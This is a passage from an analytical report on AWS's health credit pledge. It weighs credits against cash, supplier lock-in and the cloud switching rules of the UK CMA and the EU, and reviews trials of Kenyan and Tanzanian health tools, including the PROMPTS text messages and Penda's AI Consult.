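AWS says on the program's main page that it also judges an applicant's measures of impact and plan for sustaining the project. If the health program applies the same criteria, it should screen out some projects that could not continue after the credits end.

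Small organizations have more trouble meeting the requirement to already have cloud skills. AWS's experts advise the education awardees and give demonstrations, but they don't build anything. A rural clinic without a software developer would have to hire one before it could apply. AWS sometimes gives more than credits. According to AWS, one of its awards for children's health combines up to $150,000 in credits with technical guidance, training and up to $200,000 in unrestricted funds.

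### A clinic network with a $150,000 credit

A hypothetical network of clinics spends $1 million a year in total and receives a $150,000 credit, close to the average award in the earlier program, to use within two years. For now, we assume that the network pays list prices, that prices don't change and that it can put the credit toward its existing bill.

The result depends mostly on the size of that bill. The table shows a network that spends 3% of its budget on cloud services, with and without new projects, and one that spends 15%.

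| | 3% of budget, nothing new | 3% of budget, new projects use up the credit | 15% of budget, nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cloud bill before the award | $30,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Credit used | $60,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Credit forfeited | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Cash freed over two years | $60,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Months the credit lasts | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Yearly cloud bill afterwards | $30,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |

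The network with the small bill and no new projects forfeits 60% of its award. It still saves $30,000 a year, which it can spend on anything, including part of a nurse's salary.

If the same network starts new projects that cost $45,000 a year, it uses the whole credit and saves no more cash than before. When the credit ends, its cloud bill is two and a half times what it was and takes up 7.5% of the budget. It must then find another $45,000 a year or close the projects. Patients may have benefited a good deal by then, so this isn't necessarily a bad outcome, but the network should plan for it before applying.

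The network with the large bill gains most. It uses up the credit in the first year, saving $150,000, and pays its usual bill from the thirteenth month, so it never needs the second year. An organization like this was already paying for its computing, so the credit may do less to bring new technology to patients than one would expect from the savings.

Relaxing the assumptions makes the credit less valuable. If the network with the large bill normally gets 20% off and loses the discount while it uses the credit, its services cost $187,500 a year at list price. The credit then lasts less than ten months and saves $120,000. If AWS restricts the award to a new project, none of these networks can apply it to an existing bill, so it frees no cash.

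We can also use the middle case to roughly check the idea that credits are mainly a way to win customers. AWS gives up $60,000 in payments from the network and spends about $55,000 on serving the new projects, at 61 cents per dollar. If the network keeps the projects afterwards, AWS earns about $17,000 a year from them at its average margin, so it would need almost seven years to recover its $115,000. For an ordinary clinic network, that doesn't look like an especially lucrative sales tactic, though the payback would be faster if spare capacity made the new services cheap to provide or if the network kept growing.

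### Falling AI prices

Prices will change over two years, especially for AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year about two years later.

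This is compatible with rising chip prices. An hour on a chip costs more than it used to, but newer models can do the same task in a small fraction of the time.

Suppose the $45,000 of new projects in the example is spent entirely on running language models. If prices fell at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the same work would cost about $2,000 a year by the time the credit ended, and at the 13-fold rate it would cost less than $300. The network's total bill would then be $30,000 to $32,000 instead of $75,000, and it could easily keep the projects.

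If AI prices fell steadily over the two years, the network would also use only about $77,000 to $88,000 of its $150,000 award and forfeit the rest. An award sized to today's prices will therefore be too large for a project that mostly runs AI models.

The bill could stay high because storage, databases and phone messages, which make up most of the cost of many health projects, don't get cheaper nearly this fast. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market cost. The price of answering a benchmark question excludes the staff time needed to check a model's advice before it reaches a patient.

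Customers also tend to use more of a service as it gets cheaper. Amazon reports that the amount of text models processed on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on the service. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but the large companies' bills rose steeply while prices were falling. A health network's bill could also rise despite lower prices, on a smaller scale, if it moves from text reminders to an agent that holds long phone conversations.

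Clinics also don't get these savings automatically. In the largest price drop that Roodman and Bye describe, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, the cheaper answers came from a different model. To get such a saving, a clinic has to switch models and check again that the new one gives its patients safe answers, which takes staff time.

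## Credits compared with cash, and dependence on one supplier

Economists call a gift of goods or services an in-kind transfer. It works like cash if the recipient would have spent at least as much on the same thing anyway, because the recipient can spend the savings however it likes. If the gift is worth more than the recipient would have spent, it changes what the recipient buys.

### When a credit works like cash

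Suppose a charity spends $500,000 a year, including $40,000 (8%) on AWS. A $25,000 credit cuts its AWS bill to $15,000. The charity can then spend the $25,000 it saves on anything else, as it could with a check for that amount.

A $100,000 credit, however, restricts the charity's spending more than cash would. If the charity got $100,000 in cash and kept spending 8% of its budget on computing, it would spend $48,000 on computing and $552,000 on everything else. With the credit, it can spend at most $500,000 on everything else, because that's all the cash it has. If it uses the whole credit, $52,000 that it would have spent on salaries, medicines and rent goes to computing instead.

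The charity has its own budget M and receives a gift G. It spends c on computing and x on everything else. With cash, it can choose any mix where x + c = M + G. With a credit, x also can't exceed M. This extra limit only matters if the charity would have spent less than G on computing if the gift had been cash. For this charity, the limit starts to matter when the gift exceeds about $43,500, which is slightly more than its present computing bill because a richer charity would buy a little more computing.

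A credit that AWS ties to a new project steers a charity's spending toward that project, whatever the credit's size. If a foundation's grant already pays for the charity's hosting and credits then cover that bill, the charity may have to ask the foundation before it spends the savings on nurses.

Research on households suggests that people don't always behave as the theory predicts. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro (2018) used grocery records from the United States and found that an extra dollar of food stamps raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, compared with about 10 cents for an extra dollar of cash. In theory the two should have the same effect, because most recipients spend more on food than their benefit covers. But in an experiment in about 200 Mexican villages, Jesse Cunha (2014) found few differences between households that received boxes of food and those that received cash.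 The households given cash also bought nutritious food.

These results don't carry over directly to charities. A family can move money from groceries to rent the same day, while a charity has a board-approved budget and often several grants that pay only for particular things. Rigid budgets should make credits more likely to end up as extra computing, though theory offers only weak support for this.

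### The arguments for credits and for cash

The main argument for credits is that AWS can provide computing for less than a charity would pay for it, so it can afford to give more. Whether this argument holds depends on the services the charity wouldn't otherwise have bought. In the earlier example of a $100 credit, the clinic saved $48 on its bill and AWS lost the same amount, so that part was an even trade. The clinic also got $40 of extra services, which it valued at $20.

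At 61 cents on the dollar, the extra services cost AWS about $24. The whole credit then costs AWS $72 and is worth $68 to the clinic, which would have been slightly better off with $72 in cash. But if AWS runs the extra services on idle servers for $8, the credit costs it only $56, and the clinic would much rather have the credit than $56 in cash. Credits are therefore better than cash when recipients value the extra services at more than AWS spends on them. This is more likely when AWS has spare capacity than when AI chips are scarce.

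Offering credits instead of cash also narrows the pool of applicants. Nearly every charity would apply for cash, but credits mostly attract those with some use for computing. This leaves out a clinic whose main problem is unreliable power. The ban on selling credits also makes them harder to steal than cash.

Another argument for credits is that charities underspend on technology because donors dislike paying for overhead. A credit avoids this problem because nobody can divert it to a purpose that appeals more to donors. Expert help can be worth more than the credits to a small organization that wouldn't know whom to hire. But AWS's engineers know AWS's services best and will tend to recommend them.

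The case for cash is that a charity usually understands its own problems better than a cloud company does. A charity given $100,000 in cash can spend it on computing if that is the best use, or on something else, such as hiring two nurses. Leaving aside donors who dislike overhead, the charity is never worse off with cash than with the same amount in credits. Credits can be better only if AWS gives more this way than it would in cash, or if the charity would spend cash badly.

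A charity also has to pay for staff, training, phones and internet connections to make the technology useful. If computing makes up 10% of a project's cost, the charity needs $1.35 million from elsewhere to make full use of a $150,000 credit. Credits are therefore most useful to organizations that already have money, which is awkward for a program aimed at underserved communities. The evaluation of the earlier program is consistent with this, since 40% of its respondents did not name computing costs as the largest barrier.

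### What happens when nonprofits get cash

The best-known research on large cash gifts to nonprofits is about the giving of MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares. Scott gives mostly unrestricted money, which recipients can spend on anything that serves their missions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organization that advises foundations, followed recipients over three years by surveying hundreds of organizations and interviewing some of their leaders. It published its reports between 2022 and 2025. The median gift was about $5 million, far more than a typical grant from a large foundation.

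Leaders overwhelmingly reported that the gifts had strengthened their finances and helped them do more of their work. They expanded programs, raised pay, improved their systems and put money into reserves. Few recipients reported the "financial cliff" that some other donors had expected, in which a nonprofit grows quickly on one big gift and then has to shrink when the money runs out.

The recipients may have described Scott's gifts favorably because she might give again, and the survey of AWS awardees has the same problem. Scott's team also picked organizations it thought were well run, and there was no comparison group to show how they would have done without the gifts. The median gift was more than 30 times the average award in AWS's earlier health program, so some of the benefit may come from the size of the gifts rather than their flexibility.

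Still, the research is decent evidence that nonprofits can handle unrestricted money. It also suggests one advantage of cash over credits, which expire and so can't be kept in reserve for a bad year.

The Ford Foundation tried something in between with BUILD, which gave about 300 organizations five-year flexible grants and set aside money to strengthen the organizations themselves. The outside evaluators credited the combination of long commitments, flexible money and dedicated support. That counts in favor of AWS's technical help, provided that cash comes with it.

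A direct test would randomly assign clinics to receive $150,000 in credits, $150,000 in cash, or cash equal to what the credits cost AWS. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so the comparison rests on theory and on studies of rather different gifts.

### How other pledges divide the money

AWS itself gives cash in some of its programs. The AWS Imagine Grant, its annual competition for nonprofits, offers three kinds of award in the United States, and in each of them AWS sets a higher ceiling for unrestricted cash than for credits:

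- The Pathfinder award, for projects at the frontier of AI, includes up to $200,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits.
- Go Further, Faster, for other ambitious cloud projects, includes up to $150,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits.
- Momentum to Modernize, for basic work such as moving old servers to the cloud, includes up to $50,000 in cash and $20,000 in credits.

All three come with training and help from AWS specialists. Cash makes up 60% to 71% of the maximum award, and the share is highest for the nonprofits with the most basic needs. This makes sense because moving an old database mostly takes people's time. AWS decides the actual amounts, so a winner may get less than the maximum in cash or credits.

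If AWS divided its $100 million for health the way it divides Go Further, Faster awards, $60 million would be cash. AWS apparently thinks a nonprofit in Ohio needs cash to use the cloud, and it's hard to see why a clinic network in Kisumu would need it less. The Imagine Grant is open only to nonprofits in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though American winners can work abroad. The health program is open to applicants from anywhere but gives them credits. This may be partly because paying cash to organizations in dozens of countries involves more legal checks than crediting an account.

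AWS's pledge of $10 million for children's health was also a mixture of cash and credits. Amazon describes $3 million of it as a philanthropic commitment, with $1 million each for Children's National Hospital in Washington, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio and the Children's Brain Tumor Network in Philadelphia. The other $7 million was to go through a special category of the Imagine Grant, which is by invitation only in 2026. Amazon doesn't say how much of the $7 million is cash, so the pledge included at least $3 million in cash and possibly much more.

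In October 2026, five weeks before the health announcement, Amazon made a much larger pledge to communities near its data centers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash*, reported that the program, Built Together, would spend more than $1 billion over five years. It will cover what students still owe for certain community college courses after financial aid and pay for energy upgrades in more than 30,000 homes. Local officials and community groups will help choose other projects, which could include roads, fire equipment, affordable housing and food assistance.

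Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, described this part as "providing resources and letting communities decide," which is close to the standard case for cash. He also promised transparent reporting on outcomes, while AWS's page on the health program contains no such promise. Built Together also serves Amazon's interests. The college courses include heating and cooling, fiber optics and IT, all useful to a company that builds data centers, and Amazon's training centers will prepare workers for jobs with Amazon and its contractors.

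Amazon has a pressing reason to be generous with its data center program. Osmonbekov counts more than 100 proposed moratoriums on data centers, and Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*, describes the program as an effort to win acceptance for them. A county that can refuse a building permit has bargaining power that a health charity lacks. Residents worried about their electricity bills would also have had little use for cloud credits.

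The closest comparison in global health is Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic, to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The total combines funding, technology and technical support, but the partners did not say in the announcement how much of each it includes. Because one partner is a foundation that gives cash, the program can at least pay for things that a technology company doesn't sell.

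| Pledge | Total | Cash | Credits and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Health Impact Initiative | $100 million over five years | None announced | Cloud and AI credits |
| AWS children's health pledge | $10 million | At least $3 million | Undisclosed share of the other $7 million |
| AWS Imagine Grant, Pathfinder award | Up to $300,000 per winner, plus help | Up to $200,000 | Up to $100,000 in credits, plus training and specialists |
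| Amazon's Built Together | Over $1 billion over five years | College costs and local projects; amounts undisclosed | Job training and home upgrades |
| Horizon1000 | $50 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

AWS's $50 million generative AI program, which ran from June 2024 to June 2026 and offered credits, training and expertise, is the closest in form to the new one. The factors AWS listed for awarding credits included an applicant's experience building new technology, its skills in generative AI and evidence that people would adopt the result. These are sensible ways to avoid wasting credits, but applied to health charities, they would also favor the organizations that need the least help.

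### How a customer becomes locked in

A charity that spends a cash grant on computing can choose any supplier or buy its own server. Credits commit it to one supplier from the start, and switching becomes harder as the project grows.

Credits let customers try a cloud provider's services for free. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which spent almost two years investigating the cloud market, found that most providers it contacted offered them. *Appendix B*, part of the CMA's working evidence, describes credits as a way to encourage customers to try a provider's services, and a CMA glossary classes them as "a form of discounting" that providers use to get customers to switch clouds or use more.

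Some AWS services, such as a plain Linux server, are much the same at any cloud provider. Others are proprietary, meaning that only AWS offers them in that form. One example is DynamoDB, a database that AWS designed and runs. A charity's developer can have it working in an afternoon and never has to install an update, but a program written for DynamoDB won't run on Google's or Microsoft's databases until someone rewrites parts of it.

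A clinic that moves to another cloud also has to rewrite its rules for which nurses, doctors and programs can open which patient records, because each cloud has its own identity and access management (IAM) system. A mistake could expose patients' records, so someone has to test the new rules carefully.

Moving stored data is another obstacle to changing suppliers. Cloud providers usually let customers put data in for free but charge an egress fee to take it out. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, a clinic with 100 gigabytes of appointment records would pay $5, too little to stop it from leaving. Eve's Ark, with its petabyte of research data, would pay $50,000. Egress fees are therefore a serious obstacle for medical imaging and genetics projects but barely affect text reminders.

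AWS waives the fees for transferring data out for customers who leave under its switching program. The waiver is less useful to customers who want to keep their archive on AWS but analyze it with another company's tools, because their data will keep moving between the two clouds.

Finally, an IT employee who has spent two years on AWS knows its menus, error messages and pricing, and much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Training from AWS adds to the skills the organization would lose by moving. If a clinic network has only one such employee, that person would also have to keep the old system running while building the new one.

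When the credit runs out, the charity has to compare the cost of moving with what it could save. If its bill is $30,000 a year and a rival is 20% cheaper, moving would save $6,000 a year. But a move that takes a developer four months at $8,000 a month would cost $32,000, which the charity would need more than five years to recover. Most charities would reasonably stay with AWS, which could even raise its price somewhat without losing them.

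Economists have long noted that this pattern can be fairer than it looks, because suppliers who know that customers will stay compete hard to win them, with low prices or free trials. The credit is partly an advance payment for later dependence. A charity that received $149,000 in credits and later overpays by $6,000 a year is still ahead for a couple of decades. The bargain is worse for a charity that received a small credit and built a large system.

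A developer can limit lock-in by using open-source databases and Kubernetes, a free system for running software in packages that work on most clouds. These tools take more skill to run. A small clinic may still be better off with a proprietary service that needs little maintenance, because a system that nobody can maintain is more dangerous to patients than an expensive one.

### The findings of the cloud inquiries

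The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025) concluded that competition in the UK cloud market wasn't working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic infrastructure, measured across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google, in third place, had 5% to 10%. AWS and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

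The 1% figure alone doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. Customers told the CMA that they valued service quality and new features. But the CMA also found barriers similar to those above, including egress fees, differences between the providers' services and staff skills that don't transfer. It found that egress fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data, and a small research charity with a large archive belongs to both groups.

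Small customers were also less likely to use several clouds at once, so they have less practice at moving work between them. The CMA calculated that if weak competition made prices 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year, but it didn't claim that 5% was the actual figure.

Some companies had complained that smaller providers couldn't match the credits offered by AWS, Microsoft and Google. The CMA accepted that this might hurt the smaller providers but decided that credits weren't currently harming competition. It added that harm "could materialise in future if their value grew or scope changed."

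The CMA's findings on credits give critics of AWS's pledge little support. The new program comes to $20 million a year worldwide, less than 0.2% of the £10.5 billion that customers in the UK alone spent on cloud services in 2024, so it's far too small to change the market. But the CMA was assessing competition across the whole market, and even credits that do no harm there can leave a clinic unable to pay its bill or move its system to another supplier.

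The CMA inquiry that examined AWS also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some Microsoft software more expensive or less useful on AWS and Google than on Microsoft's own cloud. A hospital that depends on such software may therefore prefer Microsoft's cloud for reasons unrelated to credits.

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on cloud computing in 2023. Its staff summarized the responses that November. Respondents' concerns included egress fees, software licensing and contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend. The staff presented these as respondents' complaints and made no finding that any company had broken the law.

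In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the deals required the developers to spend much of that money on their investors' clouds. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers. Credits are similar in that the support also comes back to the provider as use of its services. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, however, a rural clinic can't hire lawyers to negotiate its terms or engineers to move its systems.

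### Switching rules in December 2026

The CMA's inquiry group had recommended that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it set binding rules for them. In *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers*, its public response, Amazon wrote that it was "disappointed" by the recommendation, given how fast AI was changing the industry. Amazon argued that customers are free to choose and combine suppliers, and pointed to new tools for managing several clouds and free advice on using them.

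In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to investigate either company's cloud business for the time being. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS instead gave UK customers 180 days, up from 90, to move their data out for free, and agreed to charge them no more than cost for moving data between clouds they use side by side. The longer period is useful for a hospital with a large archive. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Google had considered 60 days long enough for its own customers.

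Opinions on the decision differed. Computer Weekly described AWS as "off the hook" in *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* that the companies' steps are non-binding. That's true of their dealings with the regulator, but AWS also wrote the switching terms into its UK contracts, so customers can enforce them.

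*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for moving data to another provider and had started linking their data centers to rivals', beginning with Google's. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds and to move whole systems. It plans another review in spring 2027. A full investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

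On November 19, the CMA asked developers about their use of IAM and Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Answers are due by December 3 (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026), so any new demands on AWS are still some time away.

The European Union chose to legislate, and its Data Act has applied to cloud contracts since September 12, 2025. A customer who wants to switch providers can be required to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. Providers can still charge what a switch costs them, including egress fees, but the Act bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. After that date, they can still charge at cost for transferring data between clouds that a customer uses in parallel. To comply with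 the Act, AWS has published the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services.

These rules mainly deal with fees and contracts, and do less about rewriting software and retraining staff, which make up most of the cost for a small clinic with little data. AI may do more to reduce that cost. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching at least somewhat, and a program that translates database code could shorten the four-month move in the example above to a few weeks. If the move took one month, it would cost $8,000 and pay for itself in 16 months. Someone would still need to check that no patient records were lost.

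AWS's 180-day period and new contract terms are for UK customers, and the Data Act protects customers in the EU. An awardee in Kenya is not entitled to either, although AWS's basic free-switching program is available worldwide. Awardees outside Europe could ask for the same terms in their award agreements, which would cost AWS very little.

### What nonprofits do when credits end

There is little evidence on what recipients do after their credits run out, even though cloud companies have long given credits away. AWS's figures for its earlier health program include the number of awards and people reached, but not how many of the 403 awardees continued as paying AWS customers, moved elsewhere or shut their projects down. AWS could work out most of this from its billing records.

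If awardees switched at the rate the CMA found for UK cloud customers, roughly four of the 403 would change provider in a year. Charities may be more inclined to move than ordinary customers when their free period ends, because their bill goes from nothing to the full price, but they also have fewer engineers to do it. The CMA's figure doesn't cover organizations that abandon a project, which may be the more common outcome for a charity without money.

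Past winners of the Imagine Grant usually can't rely on another award to keep an existing service running, because AWS lets them apply again only with a project that differs clearly in nature, scope or stage. AWS also judges applicants partly on whether their plan for sustaining the project is viable. That should exclude some of the projects least likely to last, but a plan written two years in advance is mostly a forecast of what other donors will give.

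Technology donors can also reduce what they give. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving nonprofits free licenses for Microsoft 365 Business Premium, its office software with added security features, and offered them a free basic version and discounts instead. Nonprofits that relied on Business Premium had to pay for it, use the basic version or switch to another product. A charity with cloud credits, by contrast, knows from the start when they will end, and it can estimate its later bills from what it would owe each month without them.

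## Trials of tools for care access and for women's and children's health

A charity has little reason to keep paying for cloud services after its credits end unless the software helps its patients. Studies can test whether a tool improves what patients or clinicians know, the care patients receive, or patients' health. An improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next, since a pregnant woman can learn that heavy bleeding is an emergency but have no way to get to a hospital.

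The studies below test tools, not the effect of AWS's credits, because none compares organizations that received credits with similar ones that didn't. The Health Equity Initiative supported two of the tools with evidence on care or health, a text-message service in Kenya and an emergency transport service in Tanzania and Lesotho.

### Text messages for mothers in Kenya

Jacaranda Health, the maternal health nonprofit that AWS supported, has a free text-message service called PROMPTS for pregnant women and new mothers. According to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, PROMPTS began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after they gave birth. There were too few workers to make all the home visits, so Jacaranda turned the checklist into texts.

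A woman usually joins at her clinic and chooses English or Swahili. She then gets 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the baby's first year. The messages remind her of appointments, describe the signs of labor and explain which symptoms mean she should go to a hospital at once.

A woman can also text a question to the helpdesk. Software identifies each question's topic and urgency and automatically answers about 86% of them. Trained staff handle the rest around the clock and reply to the most urgent messages within a minute. If a woman seems to be at risk, the helpdesk refers her for care. Her outcome then depends on whether she can reach a hospital and on the care available there.

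In January 2024, AWS reported that attendance at prenatal checkups had risen 27% among PROMPTS users. It also reported that twice as many mothers were using family planning services after birth, and that 80% of the women the helpdesk referred received care. AWS didn't say what it was comparing these users with.

A large randomized trial gives much better evidence of what the service does. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 40 health facilities either to invite pregnant women to join PROMPTS or to carry on as usual. They enrolled 6,139 women and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth. About 85% of women at the facilities assigned to offer PROMPTS said they had received pregnancy messages, compared with 9% at the others.

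| Measure | Usual care | Invited to PROMPTS | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of labor a woman could list | 1.81 | 2.04 | Yes |
| Danger signs in pregnancy, questions answered correctly | 67% | 71% | Yes |
| Prenatal visits | 4.65 | 4.73 | No |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% | Yes |
| Birth in a health facility | 98% | 99% | No |
| Baby always sleeps on its back | 3% | 5% | Yes |

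The right-hand column reflects results after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, such as age and schooling.

The 27% increase in prenatal visits looks very doubtful in light of this trial. The women were about 30 weeks pregnant when they joined, and those in the usual-care group made about 2.75 further visits each, so a 27% increase would be roughly 0.7 of a visit. The trial's estimate was 0.1, and the upper end of the 95% range was 0.23, or about 0.3 after allowing for women who never signed up. The effect could be larger for women who join early in pregnancy, since they have more visits ahead of them, but the trial doesn't show that.

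AWS's figure might still be accurate but reflect something other than the effect of PROMPTS. Women who sign up may have been more motivated from the start, as with Healthvana's patients, and any woman's total number of visits rises as her pregnancy goes on. In the usual-care group, which was not invited to PROMPTS, the average rose from 1.9 visits to 4.65.

The 80% figure for referrals has a similar problem, because some of the women whom the helpdesk referred would probably have gone to a clinic anyway. In the trial's usual-care group, 54% of women sought care for at least one danger sign during pregnancy, though the referred women may have been sicker than the average woman in the trial.

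The claim about family planning has somewhat better support. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020) reports Jacaranda's randomized trial of a forerunner of PROMPTS at three facilities. Women who received the messages were more likely to use family planning after birth. In the larger trial, the share of women who discussed family planning with a provider rose from 53% to 61%, although this result weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

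The increase in postnatal care matters most because PROMPTS is so cheap. Jacaranda estimates that it costs 74 cents per woman over her whole time on the service. If about seven more women in every 100 get the recommended visits, the service costs roughly $10 for each additional woman who gets them, excluding what the clinics spend on seeing her.

But the postnatal result is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers hadn't registered this measure in advance, and with only 40 facilities, chance differences between the groups can matter a lot. Without the adjustments for women's backgrounds, only two of the trial's six areas, knowledge and newborn care, clearly improved. The researchers also relied on women's own reports, and a woman who has just received dozens of messages about checkups may be more inclined to say she attended them.

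The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths among mothers or babies. It found no clear overall improvement in whether women sought care for danger signs, which is probably the behavior most likely to prevent a death.

AWS also reported that the accuracy of PROMPTS's triage, the sorting of messages by urgency, had risen from 78% to 88%. Cutting errors from 22 to 12 in every 100 messages is a big improvement, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many emergencies the software misses. If two messages in 100 were urgent, a program that called every message routine would be 98% accurate and miss both. The trial can't measure how well the triage catches emergencies either, because it tested the messages, reminders and helpdesk as one package.

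It is also hard to say how much of PROMPTS would exist without AWS. Vatsa and colleagues don't mention the company. Their trial began in November 2021, about two months after AWS launched the Health Equity Initiative, and PROMPTS had already enrolled 750,000 women by then. Over two million more have joined since, and the credits may have helped.

### AI advice for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI studied a tool called AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the clinical officer's notes for mistakes during the visit.

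The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still keep the original plan.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described how this can help. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until she saw a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This is a good example of how the tool should work, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it works this way.

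The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to the two groups. The groups' visits total 39,579, slightly fewer than the 39,849 in the abstract. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the researchers report no support from AWS.

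A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published results imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the AI group and 35% in the other group, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

The reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The largest improvement, a 32% drop in errors, was in recording the patient's history and examination, which fits this explanation. But clinicians with AI also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, and longer notes alone wouldn't produce that.

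Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients gave an answer.

Patients' reactions may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients whose clinicians gave them an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12%). Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic and were happy to get one.

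*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, which examined health outcomes more carefully. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again randomly assigned clinicians. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included patients who returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or were harmed by a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the published account doesn't mention AWS.

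Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could suggest that treatment failed for a smaller share of patients in the AI group, although the unadjusted share was slightly higher.

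The result changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other group. If failures are more common there, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

The quality of care did seem to improve. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, although they too worked from notes. The trial found no clear change in antibiotic use for fever, diagnosis of high blood pressure, or detection of malnutrition in children.

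This trial had too few patients to detect a small health benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for pop-up advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one, of up to about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

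Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably give better advice, but many patients would benefit only if clinicians followed it. In the second trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

Trials elsewhere have tested chatbots that patients use themselves. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* that patients in China who used a chatbot before seeing a specialist had shorter consultations. Patients did about as well using it alone as with help from staff, so some AI tools may need less support than Penda's. Shorter consultations could let a crowded hospital see more people, but they don't show that patients' health improved.

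### Emergency transport in Tanzania and Lesotho

AWS supported m-mama, a taxi service for women in labor that also carries sick newborns and women with complications after birth. A caller dials a free number and speaks to a nurse or midwife, who works through questions in an app. In about two minutes, the app shows whether the patient needs a hospital. The dispatcher then sends an ambulance or, if none is available, a local driver whom the government pays through mobile money.

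According to AWS's *Building a scalable emergency and referral service for mothers and newborns* (2025), Vodafone Foundation, the phone company's charity, began moving m-mama to AWS in September 2020 and later handed the system over to the two governments. The service now makes more than 70,000 trips a year.

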